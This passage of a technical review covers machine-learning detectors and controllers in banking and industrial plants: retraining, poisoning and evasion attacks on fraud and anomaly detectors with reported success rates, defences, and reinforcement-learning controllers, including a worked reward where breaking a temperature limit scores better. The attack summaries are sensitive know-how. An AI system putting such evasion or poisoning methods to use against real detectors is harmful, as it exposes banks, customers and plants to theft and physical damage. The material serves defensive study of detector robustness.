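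*When to Retrain* (2026) reports that production systems commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when more sophisticated methods work better, and that the old model keeps making decisions until the new one is ready. Other systems retrain when performance drops. *SHERLOCK* (2025), which describes a risk system for online shopping, starts retraining automatically when a seven-day average of its main quality measure falls by 5%. *ChequeMark* proposes a similar trigger over 30 days, but staff would have to approve the retraining, and the new model would be tested on data kept out of training. The slower trigger would allow more losses to build up, but would also give people a chance to find out why performance fell.

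The benefit of retraining may be small. In Ozechi's test, an isolation forest trained on the third period scored an F1 of 0.22 on the fourth, compared with 0.20 for the original model. Retraining also makes old explanations less reliable. Features that had explained the old model's alerts were consistently a poorer guide to the new model's decisions than features from fresh explanations.

Raman and colleagues recommended updating detectors at regular intervals after an ageing valve and a change in tank levels set off false alarms on SWaT. But regular retraining can also hide a fault that develops slowly. Suppose a clogging flow meter reads 0.1 litres per second less each day, and the detector raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds 0.3. A fixed detector raises an alarm on the fourth day. If the detector is retrained every night on the latest readings, its residuals never rise much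 above 0.1. After 100 days, the meter reads 10 litres per second too low and there has been no alarm. Keeping an older model for comparison would reveal the accumulated change. Raman and colleagues also suggested monitoring the components and telling operators when one has deteriorated too far, so that they can repair it.

### How past blocking shapes the next model

Because a bank seldom learns whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent, each fraud model partly chooses the next one's training data. Suppose that 1,000 large payments go to newly opened accounts, and 300 are fraudulent. The model blocks 900, including 290 of the frauds. The 100 that it allows are the ones that looked safest, and only 10 of them are fraudulent. What the next model learns depends on how the bank treats the blocked payments:

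| Treatment of blocked payments | Frauds in training data | Payments in training data | Apparent fraud rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave them out | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Label them all as fraud | 910 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Release a random tenth and count each one ten times | about 300 | 1,000 | about 30% |

Only the last row comes close to the true rate of 30%. Over several rounds of retraining, the first treatment can make the bank alternate between letting the fraud through and blocking it, while the second can keep genuine customers blocked indefinitely.

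Releasing suspicious payments to check whether they are genuine costs money, so Tan and colleagues instead estimated how many blocked payments were genuine from allowed payments with slightly lower risk scores. This estimate will be misleading if blocked and allowed payments differ in ways that the scores don't capture. Their system also rechecks its blocking rules every week, because a rule that stops every matching payment produces no new evidence about whether it is still needed.

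Investigators create a similar feedback loop in models that detect money laundering. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that investigators who receive many false alerts may report a transaction out of caution, and that the authorities seldom tell the bank whether a report was justified. A model trained on those reports learns to flag what made investigators cautious, which isn't necessarily laundering.

In a plant, the loop can stop a detector from adapting. If the detector retrains only on readings that raised no alarm, it will never learn about the stronger pump, because every reading with that pump running raises one. The detector still adapts to gradual changes, since no single step is large enough to raise an alarm, and a patient attacker would try to exploit this.

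### Poisoning a plant's detector

Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from, unlike evasion, which means crafting an input to get past a trained model. Two studies, from 2022 and 2023, measured what poisoning could achieve in industrial control and bank fraud detection.

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the detector, an autoencoder that retrains periodically, but controls only one sensor. The plant's controller and the detector receive the same false reading. The attacker wants the detector to accept a reading that would normally set off an alarm, such as a low level reading from a tank that is about to overflow.

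On SWaT data, the researchers tried to hide seven attacks from four versions of the detector, which examined between 2 and 30 consecutive readings at a time. The simpler of their two methods hid the attack in 25 of the 28 combinations, using between 1 and 39 false sequences. The three failures all involved the same slow attack. The method also mostly worked on BATADAL and WADI data.

Recordings make the attacker's job easier because they don't react to false readings, while a real controller does. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a simulated chemical plant. Poisoning could now disturb the process enough to shut the plant down too early, and the researchers needed two extra models to predict how the plant would respond. They still disguised all four attacks they tried. Alerts fell to zero in three attacks and from 349 to 71 in the fourth. Those 71 came too close to the shutdown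 to give operators useful warning.

Poisoning would be much harder for an attacker who doesn't know the type of detector. In 70 tests on synthetic signals, poisoned data designed for the autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional network, though it reduced that network's residuals.

Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences:

- **A lower threshold.** Attackers needed more false data, and some attacks became impossible. On SWaT, the threshold could drop from 0.2 to 0.05 without adding false alarms.
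- **A longer window of readings.** This usually made poisoning harder, and lowered the average F1 on SWaT only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.
- **Two detectors with different windows.** On synthetic signals, the attacker needed 8 false sequences to fool one detector, 5 to fool the other and 62 to fool both together.

The lower threshold may be less practical than it looks because it leaves less room for the ordinary drift that makes retraining necessary. The SWaT recording is too short to test this.

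### Poisoning a bank's fraud model

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated a thief who has taken control of customers' accounts and makes transfers that resemble their usual ones. When the bank accepts a transfer, it records it as genuine and later trains its model on it, which can make the model less likely to flag the next, larger theft.

The researchers, from the Politecnico di Milano, added synthetic frauds to two sets of real transfers from an Italian bank, of about 584,000 and 471,000 records. In their simulation, the thief trained an imitation of the bank's model on one set, and the bank trained six kinds of fraud-detection model on the other. Each attack had 30 victims and lasted eight weeks. The ranges below cover three attack strategies against all six models, which the bank retrained every two weeks.

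| What the thief knows | Total stolen | Victims the bank protected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Some of the victims' past transfers | €41,995–€349,876 | 54–91% |
| Also the model's features and retraining schedule | €50,892–€388,342 | 53–90% |
| Everything about the model | €213,026–€1,029,231 | 0% |

The bank protected a victim's account once it had spotted one fraud, but by then the thief had often taken money. Knowing the features and the schedule gave the thief no consistent advantage, so keeping them secret may help less than a bank would hope. The choice of model mattered more. Losses to a thief with the least knowledge ranged from €41,995 to €65,107 with the random forest and from €187,034 to €349,876 with the support vector machine.

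Retraining weekly instead of fortnightly made little difference in most cases, but with a neural network and a fully informed thief, weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses. The amounts stolen don't show how much of the damage came from poisoning, because each accepted theft is also a successful evasion. Even the least informed thief has a set of real bank transfers to train on, which Paladini and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to get.

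Defences that look for outliers in the training data achieved little, because the thief designs each transfer to look ordinary. The researchers instead altered randomly chosen genuine transfers to resemble such thefts and trained the models to recognise them as fraud. This sometimes completely stopped attacks by a thief with limited knowledge, and for most models it reduced the losses to a fully informed thief by 18% to 84%. One model, which combined several methods with feedback from analysts, benefited less, and its losses sometimes increased.

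The defence also raised false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. The bank in the earlier example, which has about 50,000 false alerts a day, would get roughly 6,700 to 41,000 more. A bank would have to weigh the certainty of extra false alerts every day against an attack that may never happen.

### Defences since then

Later work gives little reason to think either sector has solved the problem. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) says that researchers have studied poisoning of industrial detectors much less than evasion. They have mostly studied poisoning in detectors that keep retraining, so it remains unclear what happens when the original "normal" data are already contaminated. Simpler detectors are vulnerable too, since earlier work outside industrial settings showed that poisoning can shift what a PCA detector treats as normal.

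Defences can also do harm. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) examined models that predict a number, as many industrial detectors do. Attacks designed to be damaging and hard to notice got past existing defences, and in some cases the model performed worse with a defence than without one. The paper proposes a defence that accounts for the model's uncertainty about each data point, and reports that it reduces the impact of these attacks.

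Screening data before retraining is safer than waiting for problems to appear in the new model. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which concerns models that predict how an environment responds to actions, points out that harm may occur before monitoring reveals the problem. One screening method it tests compares each new record with a reference model's predictions and flags large differences. In a plant, a reference model trained before the pump was replaced would also flag every reading from the stronger pump, so someone who knows about the replacement still has to decide which data the detector should learn from.

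## Inputs shaped to escape detection

Evasion means shaping an input so that a trained model fails to flag it. Unlike poisoning, it doesn't change the model. A thief who steals several small sums because large ones attract attention is using a crude form of evasion. Researchers have tested how much better an attacker could do with some knowledge of the model.

### What the attacker knows and can change

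A white-box attacker knows the model's training data, features, type and trained parameters. A black-box attacker knows none of these, and a grey-box attacker knows some. Even a black-box attacker may be able to train a substitute model on similar data. If inputs that fool the substitute also fool the real model, researchers say the attack transfers.

What the attacker can change matters as much as what they know. Much of the research on evasion comes from image recognition, where an attacker can alter every pixel slightly without a person noticing. A fraudster can't alter every feature of a payment. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides these features into those the fraudster controls, those the fraudster only knows, and those the fraudster doesn't know. In the £900 example, a thief can choose the amount but can't edit the bank's record that the customer's median payment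 is £45. The payment doesn't have to look normal to a person, because investigators see only a few payments. But the thief can't practise freely, because every attempt is a real payment that may get the card blocked.

An attacker on a plant has to make the sensor readings physically consistent. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of consistency. Readings from different sensors must agree, as a tank's level must agree with its inflow. Each reading must follow plausibly from the last. The readings must also have their usual statistical properties, such as the sensor's normal amount of noise. The attacker usually also wants to cause physical damage, while an attack on an image classifier only has to make the label wrong.

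Tests that ignore these limits can be badly misleading. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) first altered loan records freely and then discarded the impossible ones, such as loans whose repayments didn't match the amount and interest rate. On average, only about 4 valid records changed the model's decision, so the model looked almost immune. When they kept the records valid throughout and changed only the fields a borrower can influence, the number rose to 2,832. For online card payments, however, changing only the fields an attacker can influence cut the number from 94 to 4. The danger therefore depends on whether the model relies on fields that an attacker can change.

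### How often disguised frauds get through

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues report the most detailed test on bank transfers. They used about 549,000 transfers from 2012–2013 and 471,000 from 2014–2015, all from the same banking group, and added synthetic frauds. They trained six detectors on the newer data, and each flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers. The simulated attacker could see a month of each victim's transactions and make transfers from the account, but could choose only the amount and the time.

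In the black-box setting, the attacker had only the older data to train a substitute model. In the second setting, the attacker also had the bank's training data. In the grey-box setting, the attacker had the older data and knew the bank's features, but did not have its training data. The table shows the share of submitted frauds that each detector missed. The ranges cover three strategies, from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000.

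| Detector | Missed without evasion | Black-box | Black-box with bank's data | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% | 57–59% | 52–65% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 6.4% | 80–87% | 76–83% | 73–93% | 100% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54–84% | 45–78% | 64–90% | 100% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 87–89% | 85–93% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 100% |
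| BankSealer, in use at the bank | 88.5% | 75–95% | 75–94% | – | 100% |

Partial knowledge gave the attacker no consistent advantage. With complete knowledge (the white-box case), every submitted fraud succeeded, because the attacker could check each one against an exact copy of the detector and submit only those that would pass. Against the random forest, the attacker had to abandon more than 60% of the planned frauds. BankSealer's results show little about evasion, since it missed most of the ordinary synthetic frauds.

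A detector can also miss most fraudulent transfers and still catch most attacks. With the first strategy, a black-box attacker made about 12 transfers per victim. The random forest missed 63% of these transfers but caught at least one from 93% of the victims. A bank that froze the account after the first detected transfer would limit the loss.

The black-box attacker in this test still needed a bank's data and access to the victim's history, both of which are hard to get. Because all the data came from one bank, the test doesn't show whether attacks would transfer between banks. The frauds were synthetic, and the researchers didn't assess the cost of each detector's false positives.

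Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested whether altered frauds that fool one model also fool another, using the public set of European card payments from 2013. With full knowledge of a logistic regression model, they altered frauds in the test data and cut the model's recall from 92% to 56%. They then gave a random forest 36 of the altered frauds that had fooled the first model, and it missed 34 (94%).

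That 94% applies only to frauds that had already evaded the first model, and both models had trained on the same data. The alterations are also unrealistic. In one example, the amount fell from €19.73 to €17.53, while each of the 28 anonymised components moved by about 2.2. A fraudster can't edit those components directly, and perhaps no real purchase would produce the altered values. The experiment shows that different models can share a weakness, but not that a fraudster could exploit it.

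Lunghi and colleagues simulated a fraudster who has neither the victim's history nor the bank's data, but adapts to which payments the bank accepts. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and gave a reward for each accepted fraud. The fraudster has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating those that have worked, because the supply of stolen cards is limited. The researchers report that the method was effective on three datasets, real and synthetic, and against two detection systems.

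This attacker is more plausible than one who needs malware on each victim's phone, but still knows the general design of the bank's system. The simulation also treats each payment separately. At a real bank, repeated payments with one card would change the card's history and could make the next payment look more suspicious. The bank may also update its model before the fraudster can make much use of a successful pattern.

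### Whether evasion costs the attacker the physical effect

In 2019, Kravchik and Shabtai argued that industrial detectors resist evasion better than image classifiers. They assumed a white-box attacker and tried to disguise attacks from the SWaT water testbed. In one attack, a falsely high reading from a level sensor causes a tank to underflow. When the detector modelled only that sensor, they found false readings that would cause the underflow without raising an alarm. When they added one more signal to the model, the readings that escaped detection no longer caused the underflow. They concluded that an attacker has to give up the physical effect to avoid detection.

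Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) found that an attacker could hide an attack from an anomaly detector while keeping its physical effect. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, they tested an autoencoder on the BATADAL and WADI datasets. The table shows the autoencoder's recall during attacks.

| Readings the attacker can change | What else the attacker can do or knows | BATADAL | WADI |
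|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replays old normal readings | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| All | Doesn't know the detector | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those from one PLC | Sees all readings, doesn't know the detector | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Those from one PLC | Sees only that PLC's readings, doesn't know the detector | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Those from one PLC | Sees all readings, knows the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |

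The researchers also manipulated equipment on the running WADI testbed in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when the readings were genuine and none when they were disguised.

The two results differ mainly because of where the attacker changes the readings. In Kravchik and Shabtai's test, the false reading has to both mislead the controller and look normal to the detector. Erba and colleagues' attacker causes the damage separately and falsifies only the reports sent from the PLCs to the supervisory system, where the detector gets its data. Those reports just have to look normal to the detector. For example, an intruder who already controls the pump can make the tank overflow while the reports show a steady level of four metres.

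Kravchik and Shabtai's claim may therefore hold for an attacker who can only falsify readings that the controller uses, but it doesn't hold for one who also controls equipment. Even the narrower claim is based on attacks from one dataset and a model's prediction of how the plant would respond. They acknowledged both limits and called for tests on a real system. Erba and colleagues assume that the intruder is already inside the plant's network and that the plant doesn't authenticate its sensor messages. In their live test, the attacker could change every reading, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

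Disguised readings that Erba and colleagues prepared without knowledge of the detector also transferred to recurrent and convolutional networks, reducing their recall on BATADAL. All these detectors learn the same normal behaviour of the plant, so readings that imitate it can fool any of them.

Simpler detectors aren't necessarily safer. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four published detectors that don't use deep learning, and misled three of them without a model of the plant's physics. In some cases, even a constant false value reduced recall to zero. A person looking at the readings could have noticed these manipulations, whereas images altered to fool a classifier usually look normal to people. The researchers attributed the fourth detector's resistance to the kinds of consistency it checked.

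### The largest harm without an alarm

A detector will never catch an attacker who knows its threshold and always stays below it, so recall isn't a useful measure against such an attacker. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed measuring the most harm the attacker can do without setting off an alarm. They plot this harm against the average time between false alarms, so that an operator can see how much a lower threshold would reduce the harm and how much more often it would raise false alarms.

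Suppose a detector predicts each level of the four-metre tank from the last reported level, so that small false changes can add up. Ignoring noise, an alarm on any residual above τ allows a total hidden error of up to nτ over n readings. The cumulative-sum rule, with allowance d and limit h, allows at most

nd + h.

In the earlier invented series, d was 3 millimetres and h was 6. A threshold on single readings would need to be at least 6 millimetres to ignore the harmless jump. With one reading a minute, that threshold would allow a hidden error of up to 720 millimetres in two hours, and the cumulative-sum rule would allow up to 366. If the tank overflows at 500 millimetres above its setpoint and a worker reads an independent gauge every two hours, only the cumulative-sum rule guarantees the worker will find the error before the tank overflows.

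Urbina and colleagues compared detectors on a water-treatment testbed, on data from a working industrial system with more than 100 PLCs, and in simulations. At the same rate of false alarms, rules that accumulate residuals over time limited the harm from undetected attacks better than the single-reading thresholds used in most earlier work. In one test, the acid pump kept running while its reported status was off, and only the cumulative rule raised an alarm. Models that used the relationships between signals also did better than models that didn't. Manipulating equipment unnoticed was harder than falsifying sensor readings unnoticed. A controller that corrects accumulated errors can also limit the harm from manipulated equipment.

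The limit on how much harm an attacker can do undetected holds only if some of the detector's input is genuine. An attacker who controls the equipment and can replace every reading, as in Erba and colleagues' live test, can cause any amount of damage without triggering an alarm.

Carminati and colleagues' white-box results give a similar measure for a bank. When the attacker planned five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 victims, the undetected loss was about €24,000 per victim with the random forest and €72,000 with logistic regression. A bank could use such figures to compare models or set a limit on the total that a customer can send to new payees in a week, though the limit would delay some genuine payments.

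### What the defences cost

Adversarial training adds disguised frauds to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, tested it on real card payments at Feedzai. They altered only what a fraudster could change, then updated the features that depend on those changes. For example, if a payment falls from 100 to 50, the card's total for the past hour must fall by 50 too.

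Training on these examples reduced the model's performance on ordinary data by 4% to 7%. Without it, moderate attacks reduced performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left the model no better than guessing. If the training always reduced performance by 5% and prevented the whole 30% drop, it would be worthwhile once about a sixth of frauds were disguised this way, but a bank rarely knows that share.

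Zeng and colleagues also found that adversarial training was the best defence for a neural network on the three datasets where they restricted attacks to realistic changes. Clipping extreme values, which takes less computation, didn't help on any of them. Adversarial training is harder to apply in plants, because detectors there usually learn only from normal readings. Kravchik and Shabtai found that adding random noise to the inputs made their models harder to evade.

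Keeping the features secret does not reduce accuracy, but it seems to protect as little against evasion as against poisoning. Protecting the complete model is more worthwhile, because an exact copy lets an attacker test every fraud in advance. Banks can also use features that are harder for a fraudster to change. Melo and colleagues asked experts to rate how difficult different changes would be for an attacker, on a scale of 0 to 100. Disguising the network connection scored 3, while switching to a completely different card scored 49. But a bank that discarded every easily changed feature would lose evidence against ordinary fraudsters, who may not bother to change those features.

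In a plant, a physically separate sensor gives the detector a reading that an intruder may be unable to change. When Erba and colleagues replayed old readings for only some of BATADAL's 43 signals, the replayed readings often contradicted the genuine ones and set off more alarms. Replay hid the attacks reliably only when it covered at least 40 signals. But separate sensors aren't enough if the detector uses them badly. On WADI, an attacker who knew how the detector worked reduced its recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing 4 of 82 signals.

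That detector averaged the squared residuals of all the signals. If one untouched sensor had a residual of 0.5 and the other 81 had residuals of zero, the average would be only 0.003. An independent gauge therefore needs its own threshold, which can cause more false alarms, especially as the gauge ages. Authenticating sensor messages would make them harder to falsify without affecting the detector's accuracy, but many older devices don't support authentication.

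Combining several models helps less if they were all trained on the same data. Zeng and colleagues averaged the scores of logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. Under attack, the combination did worse than the undefended neural network on online and simulated card payments, and about the same on loans. Models that use different evidence should be harder to evade all at once. A model that examines the receiving account may still catch a thief who disguises a payment to match the customer's history. In a plant, a physical-invariant check can supplement an autoencoder.

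If the bank acts whenever either of two models flags a payment, and each has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the combined rate could reach 1%. The bank with 50,000 false alerts a day would then have up to 100,000. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that instead merges the scores from several risk models and can limit the number of investigations. The system also adapts over time, because fraudsters change their behaviour in response to its past decisions.

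## Models that adjust industrial equipment

Some plants use models to adjust equipment as well as to detect problems for people to handle. A detector's mistake wastes an operator's time or leaves a problem unnoticed, but a faulty controller can overfill a tank and keep doing so until someone or something stops it.

### The control loop

In the four-metre tank's control loop, the PLC subtracts the level from the setpoint to get the error e, and changes the pump's speed u. It commonly uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds three terms:

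u = Kₚe + Kᵢ∫e dt + K_d(de/dt)

The first term in a PID controller responds to the present error, the second to accumulated past errors, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the constant for each term. PID control works well with one reading and one pump, but less well when several machines affect the same reading or when the best setpoint depends on the weather.

A learned model can be used in this loop in three ways. It can recommend a setpoint, which an operator accepts or ignores. It can change the setpoint within fixed limits, say from 3.8 to 4.2 metres, while the PID controller still runs the pump. A bad setpoint then moves the level by at most 20 centimetres, as long as the PID controller works. Or the model can drive the pump directly, with no ordinary controller to correct a bad command.

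Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that a model had recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres since 2016, but operators found them too much work to carry out. Google then let the system apply its own settings within a deliberately narrow range. Some equipment changes too fast for a person to approve each action. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control* (2026) describes a model that sets the voltage that keeps the plasma at the right height in the EXL-50U spherical tokamak, an experimental fusion device.

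Learned and ordinary controllers can also work together. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) used a learned model to find the best settings for a simulated industrial process and a PID controller to apply them. The combination performed as well as the best learned controller and was more reliable.

### Planning ahead with a model of the plant

Model-predictive control (MPC) is the established method for harder problems. An engineer writes a mathematical model f that predicts the plant's next condition from its present condition x and the adjustment u. At each step, the controller looks for the adjustments with the lowest total cost c over the next N steps:

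minimise c(x₀, u₀) + … + c(x_N₋₁, u_N₋₁), where xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

Model predictive control (MPC) rejects plans that would break a limit, such as a tank level above 4.5 metres. It carries out only the first adjustment in a plan, then takes new readings and plans again. Suppose electricity costs 10p per kilowatt-hour until 7 a.m. and 30p afterwards. A PID controller would hold the tank at four metres all night, while MPC could fill it to the limit before 7 a.m. If the extra water takes 40 kilowatt-hours to pump, filling the tank early saves £8.

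Model predictive control (MPC) requires somebody to build a model and keep it accurate. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason to use reinforcement learning instead. MPC also has to solve its planning problem in real time. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports that a learned controller cut energy costs by 8%, similar to published savings from MPC, with a fraction of the real-time computing. Those MPC savings came from other studies, so this was not a direct comparison. According to Lademann, Clement and colleagues, in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, researchers often test both methods only in simulation.

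### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the state is what the controller knows, the action is what it does, and the reward is a number that scores the result. Luo and colleagues, from Google, DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane, used this method on chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning. Their system made a decision every five minutes:

- The state consisted of 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flows and which machines were on.
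- The action consisted of 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps running.
- The reward was the energy used in those five minutes with a minus sign in front, so that using less scored higher.

A controller can learn from records of past operation or in a simulator, where disastrous actions do no harm. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so they began with less than a year of records and retrained the model every day as new data arrived. Ten neural networks predicted energy use and 24 readings that had to stay within limits over the next 15 minutes. The system considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings, discarded those likely to break a limit, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it tried another promising combination to gather data on its effects.

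### When breaking the limit pays

Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, improved the cooling of a simulated data centre by 22% over the simulator's built-in controller. They presented it as an advantage that "only a reward signal needs to be designed", but designing that signal can be the hardest part.

Suppose a cooling plant has to keep its water at 7°C or below. If E is the energy used in an hour, in kilowatt-hours, and T is the water temperature, the reward could be

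r = −(E + λ × max(0, T − 7)).

The penalty λ is the number of kilowatt-hours that the controller treats as equivalent to one degree above the limit. In this invented example, the controller can save 30 kilowatt-hours by switching off the second chiller, but the water then warms to 9°C.

| Second chiller | Energy | Water | Reward if λ = 10 | Reward if λ = 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On | 300 | 7°C | −300 | −300 |
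| Off | 270 | 9°C | −290 | −310 |

With a penalty of 10, the controller gets a better score by breaking the limit, so it will learn to do so in training. The penalty has to be above 15 to prevent this. But if switching off the chiller saved 50 kilowatt-hours on a hot afternoon, even a penalty of 20 would be too small. A very large penalty may make the controller keep the water much colder than necessary to avoid any risk of a violation. The formula also gives the same penalty for ten hours at one degree over the limit as for one hour at ten degrees over, although the second may be far more damaging. Squaring the excess would make the second penalty ten times as large as the first.

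Even a well-chosen penalty fails if the controller doesn't evaluate its actions over a long enough period. If the water takes 40 minutes to pass 7°C, a controller that evaluates only the next 15 minutes counts the saving but not the penalty. Luo and colleagues had this problem when choosing how many chillers to run, which the plant could change at most once every two hours, so they left that decision to hand-written rules.

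They also found it very hard to get building managers to put a value on each violation, so they used limits instead of penalties. The system added the spread among its ten networks' predictions to each prediction as a safety margin. With a limit of 45°F (about 7°C), it would accept a predicted 44.2°F if the spread was 0.5°F, but not if it was 1°F.

The limits were also hard to write. The system had 59 limits on its actions in addition to the 24 on readings, and the managers had never needed to state them explicitly. Some contradicted each other and left no permitted action. When that happened, the old rules took over. Others were so tight that the old rules violated them too.

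### What the deployments achieved

The three best-known deployments each used a different comparison:

| Where | Duration | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Nine months | Past performance | 12% better cooling efficiency at first, about 30% later |
| Two chiller plants (Luo and colleagues) | Three months each | Tuned rules, on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy |
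| Chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan | 35 days, then about a year | Manual control | 40% less steam |

Google reported these figures itself, and because it compared the new system with past performance, changes to the equipment or the weather may explain part of the gain. A local control system checked every action against its own limits, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time. There is some doubt about whether the system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to Google's.

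The chiller trials are the strongest evidence of the three, although they were run by the companies that developed the system and supplied the old controls. The two controllers ran on alternating days, so they had similar weather. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. Trane had already tuned its rules, so the savings might be larger in an ordinary building. The savings were smallest in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment was near full capacity, leaving little to optimise. An operator had to flip a switch to let the model take control, and the rules took over again if the model broke a limit by more than a set amount.

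ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at Yokkaichi. Its operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The control supplier Yokogawa trained a model on a simulator of the plant. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and entered the valve settings by hand, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. The model then controlled the valves itself for 35 days in early 2022. Operators never took over during that time, and all the product met its specification.

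The 40% saving reported by Yokogawa (2023) covers only the steam used to hold the liquid level. The model did better than people adjusting valves, but that doesn't show it would beat a good MPC system. Yokogawa says that existing automatic methods couldn't do the job. The model has now run for more than four years, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns still in place. ENEOS chose the column because ordinary control had failed there, and it doesn't plan to replace controllers that work well.

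Suppliers are now selling the technology more widely. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that it and Aramco had commissioned several AI controllers at a major gas facility. The latest version of Yokogawa's plant control system, on sale since 19 November 2026, supports AI control, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). These announcements do not show how well the products perform.

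The examples from power grids involve forecasting and research more than control. CISA mentions suppliers that build models into devices to predict a grid's frequency. Schlegel and colleagues (2025) analysed the obstacles to using reinforcement learning in grids. Grids change much faster than heating or cooling systems, so operators have less time to catch a bad action.

### A controller that did worse in the real plant

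The clearest recent failure comes from a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that ran two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. It had learned in a simulator, using a reward that combined running costs with penalties for low temperatures and frequent switching.

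| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Duration | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In the simulator, the learned controller cut costs by 18%. In the factory, it cost about 4% more than rule-based control and missed the target temperature by three times as much. It also did worse on its own reward, so badly chosen penalties can't fully explain the result. Three days is a short test, and the two factory runs started from different conditions, but the temperature gap is large. The controller ran stably, and its carbon emissions were slightly lower.

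In both settings, it also never used the second heat and power unit, and it kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging instead of saving heat for times when electricity prices were favourable. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to the lack of forecasts, the weights in the reward and the discount factor, which is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 for each three-minute step, a saving 12 hours away would count for only 9% of its value.

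### When the simulator differs from the plant

Training selects the actions that score best in the simulator, including those that work only because the simulator is wrong. If a simulator leaves out the heat lost each time a valve switches, constant switching appears to waste no heat. Researchers had carefully calibrated the Darmstadt simulator with real data, and its totals over two days were within 6% of the measured values for electricity and 5% for gas. But several of the calibrated values were at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that they were compensating for something missing from the model or for faulty measurements.

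Where it is safe, training on the real equipment avoids this gap. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compared two controllers with the same training settings, one trained on the real machine and one trained only in simulation. The controller trained on the real machine had errors about 12% to 14% smaller on three test signals and did about equally well on a fourth.

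Simulation can still be good enough for training a controller. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) reports that a controller trained without the real machine followed a changing speed command with a delay of 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for a PID controller. The PID controller may have been a weak baseline, since its delay was almost a third of the command's 12.6-second cycle.

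### Faulty sensors and unfamiliar conditions

A controller holds the reading at the setpoint, which helps only if the reading is right. If the main temperature sensor in a cooling plant reads two degrees low, the controller will let the water get two degrees too warm while every screen shows the setpoint.

In Luo and colleagues' trials, one chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. When the system set the chiller to 45°F, the main sensor read 43°F. The model learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and brought the main reading to 45°F, the maximum allowed. But if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 2°F over the limit until the model adapted.

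Past data can also lack the evidence that a controller needs. The old rules in the chiller plants nearly always chose the same settings in the same conditions, so the records contained little about what other settings would do. The model learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand without taking the settings into account, so its predictions were accurate but useless for choosing between settings.

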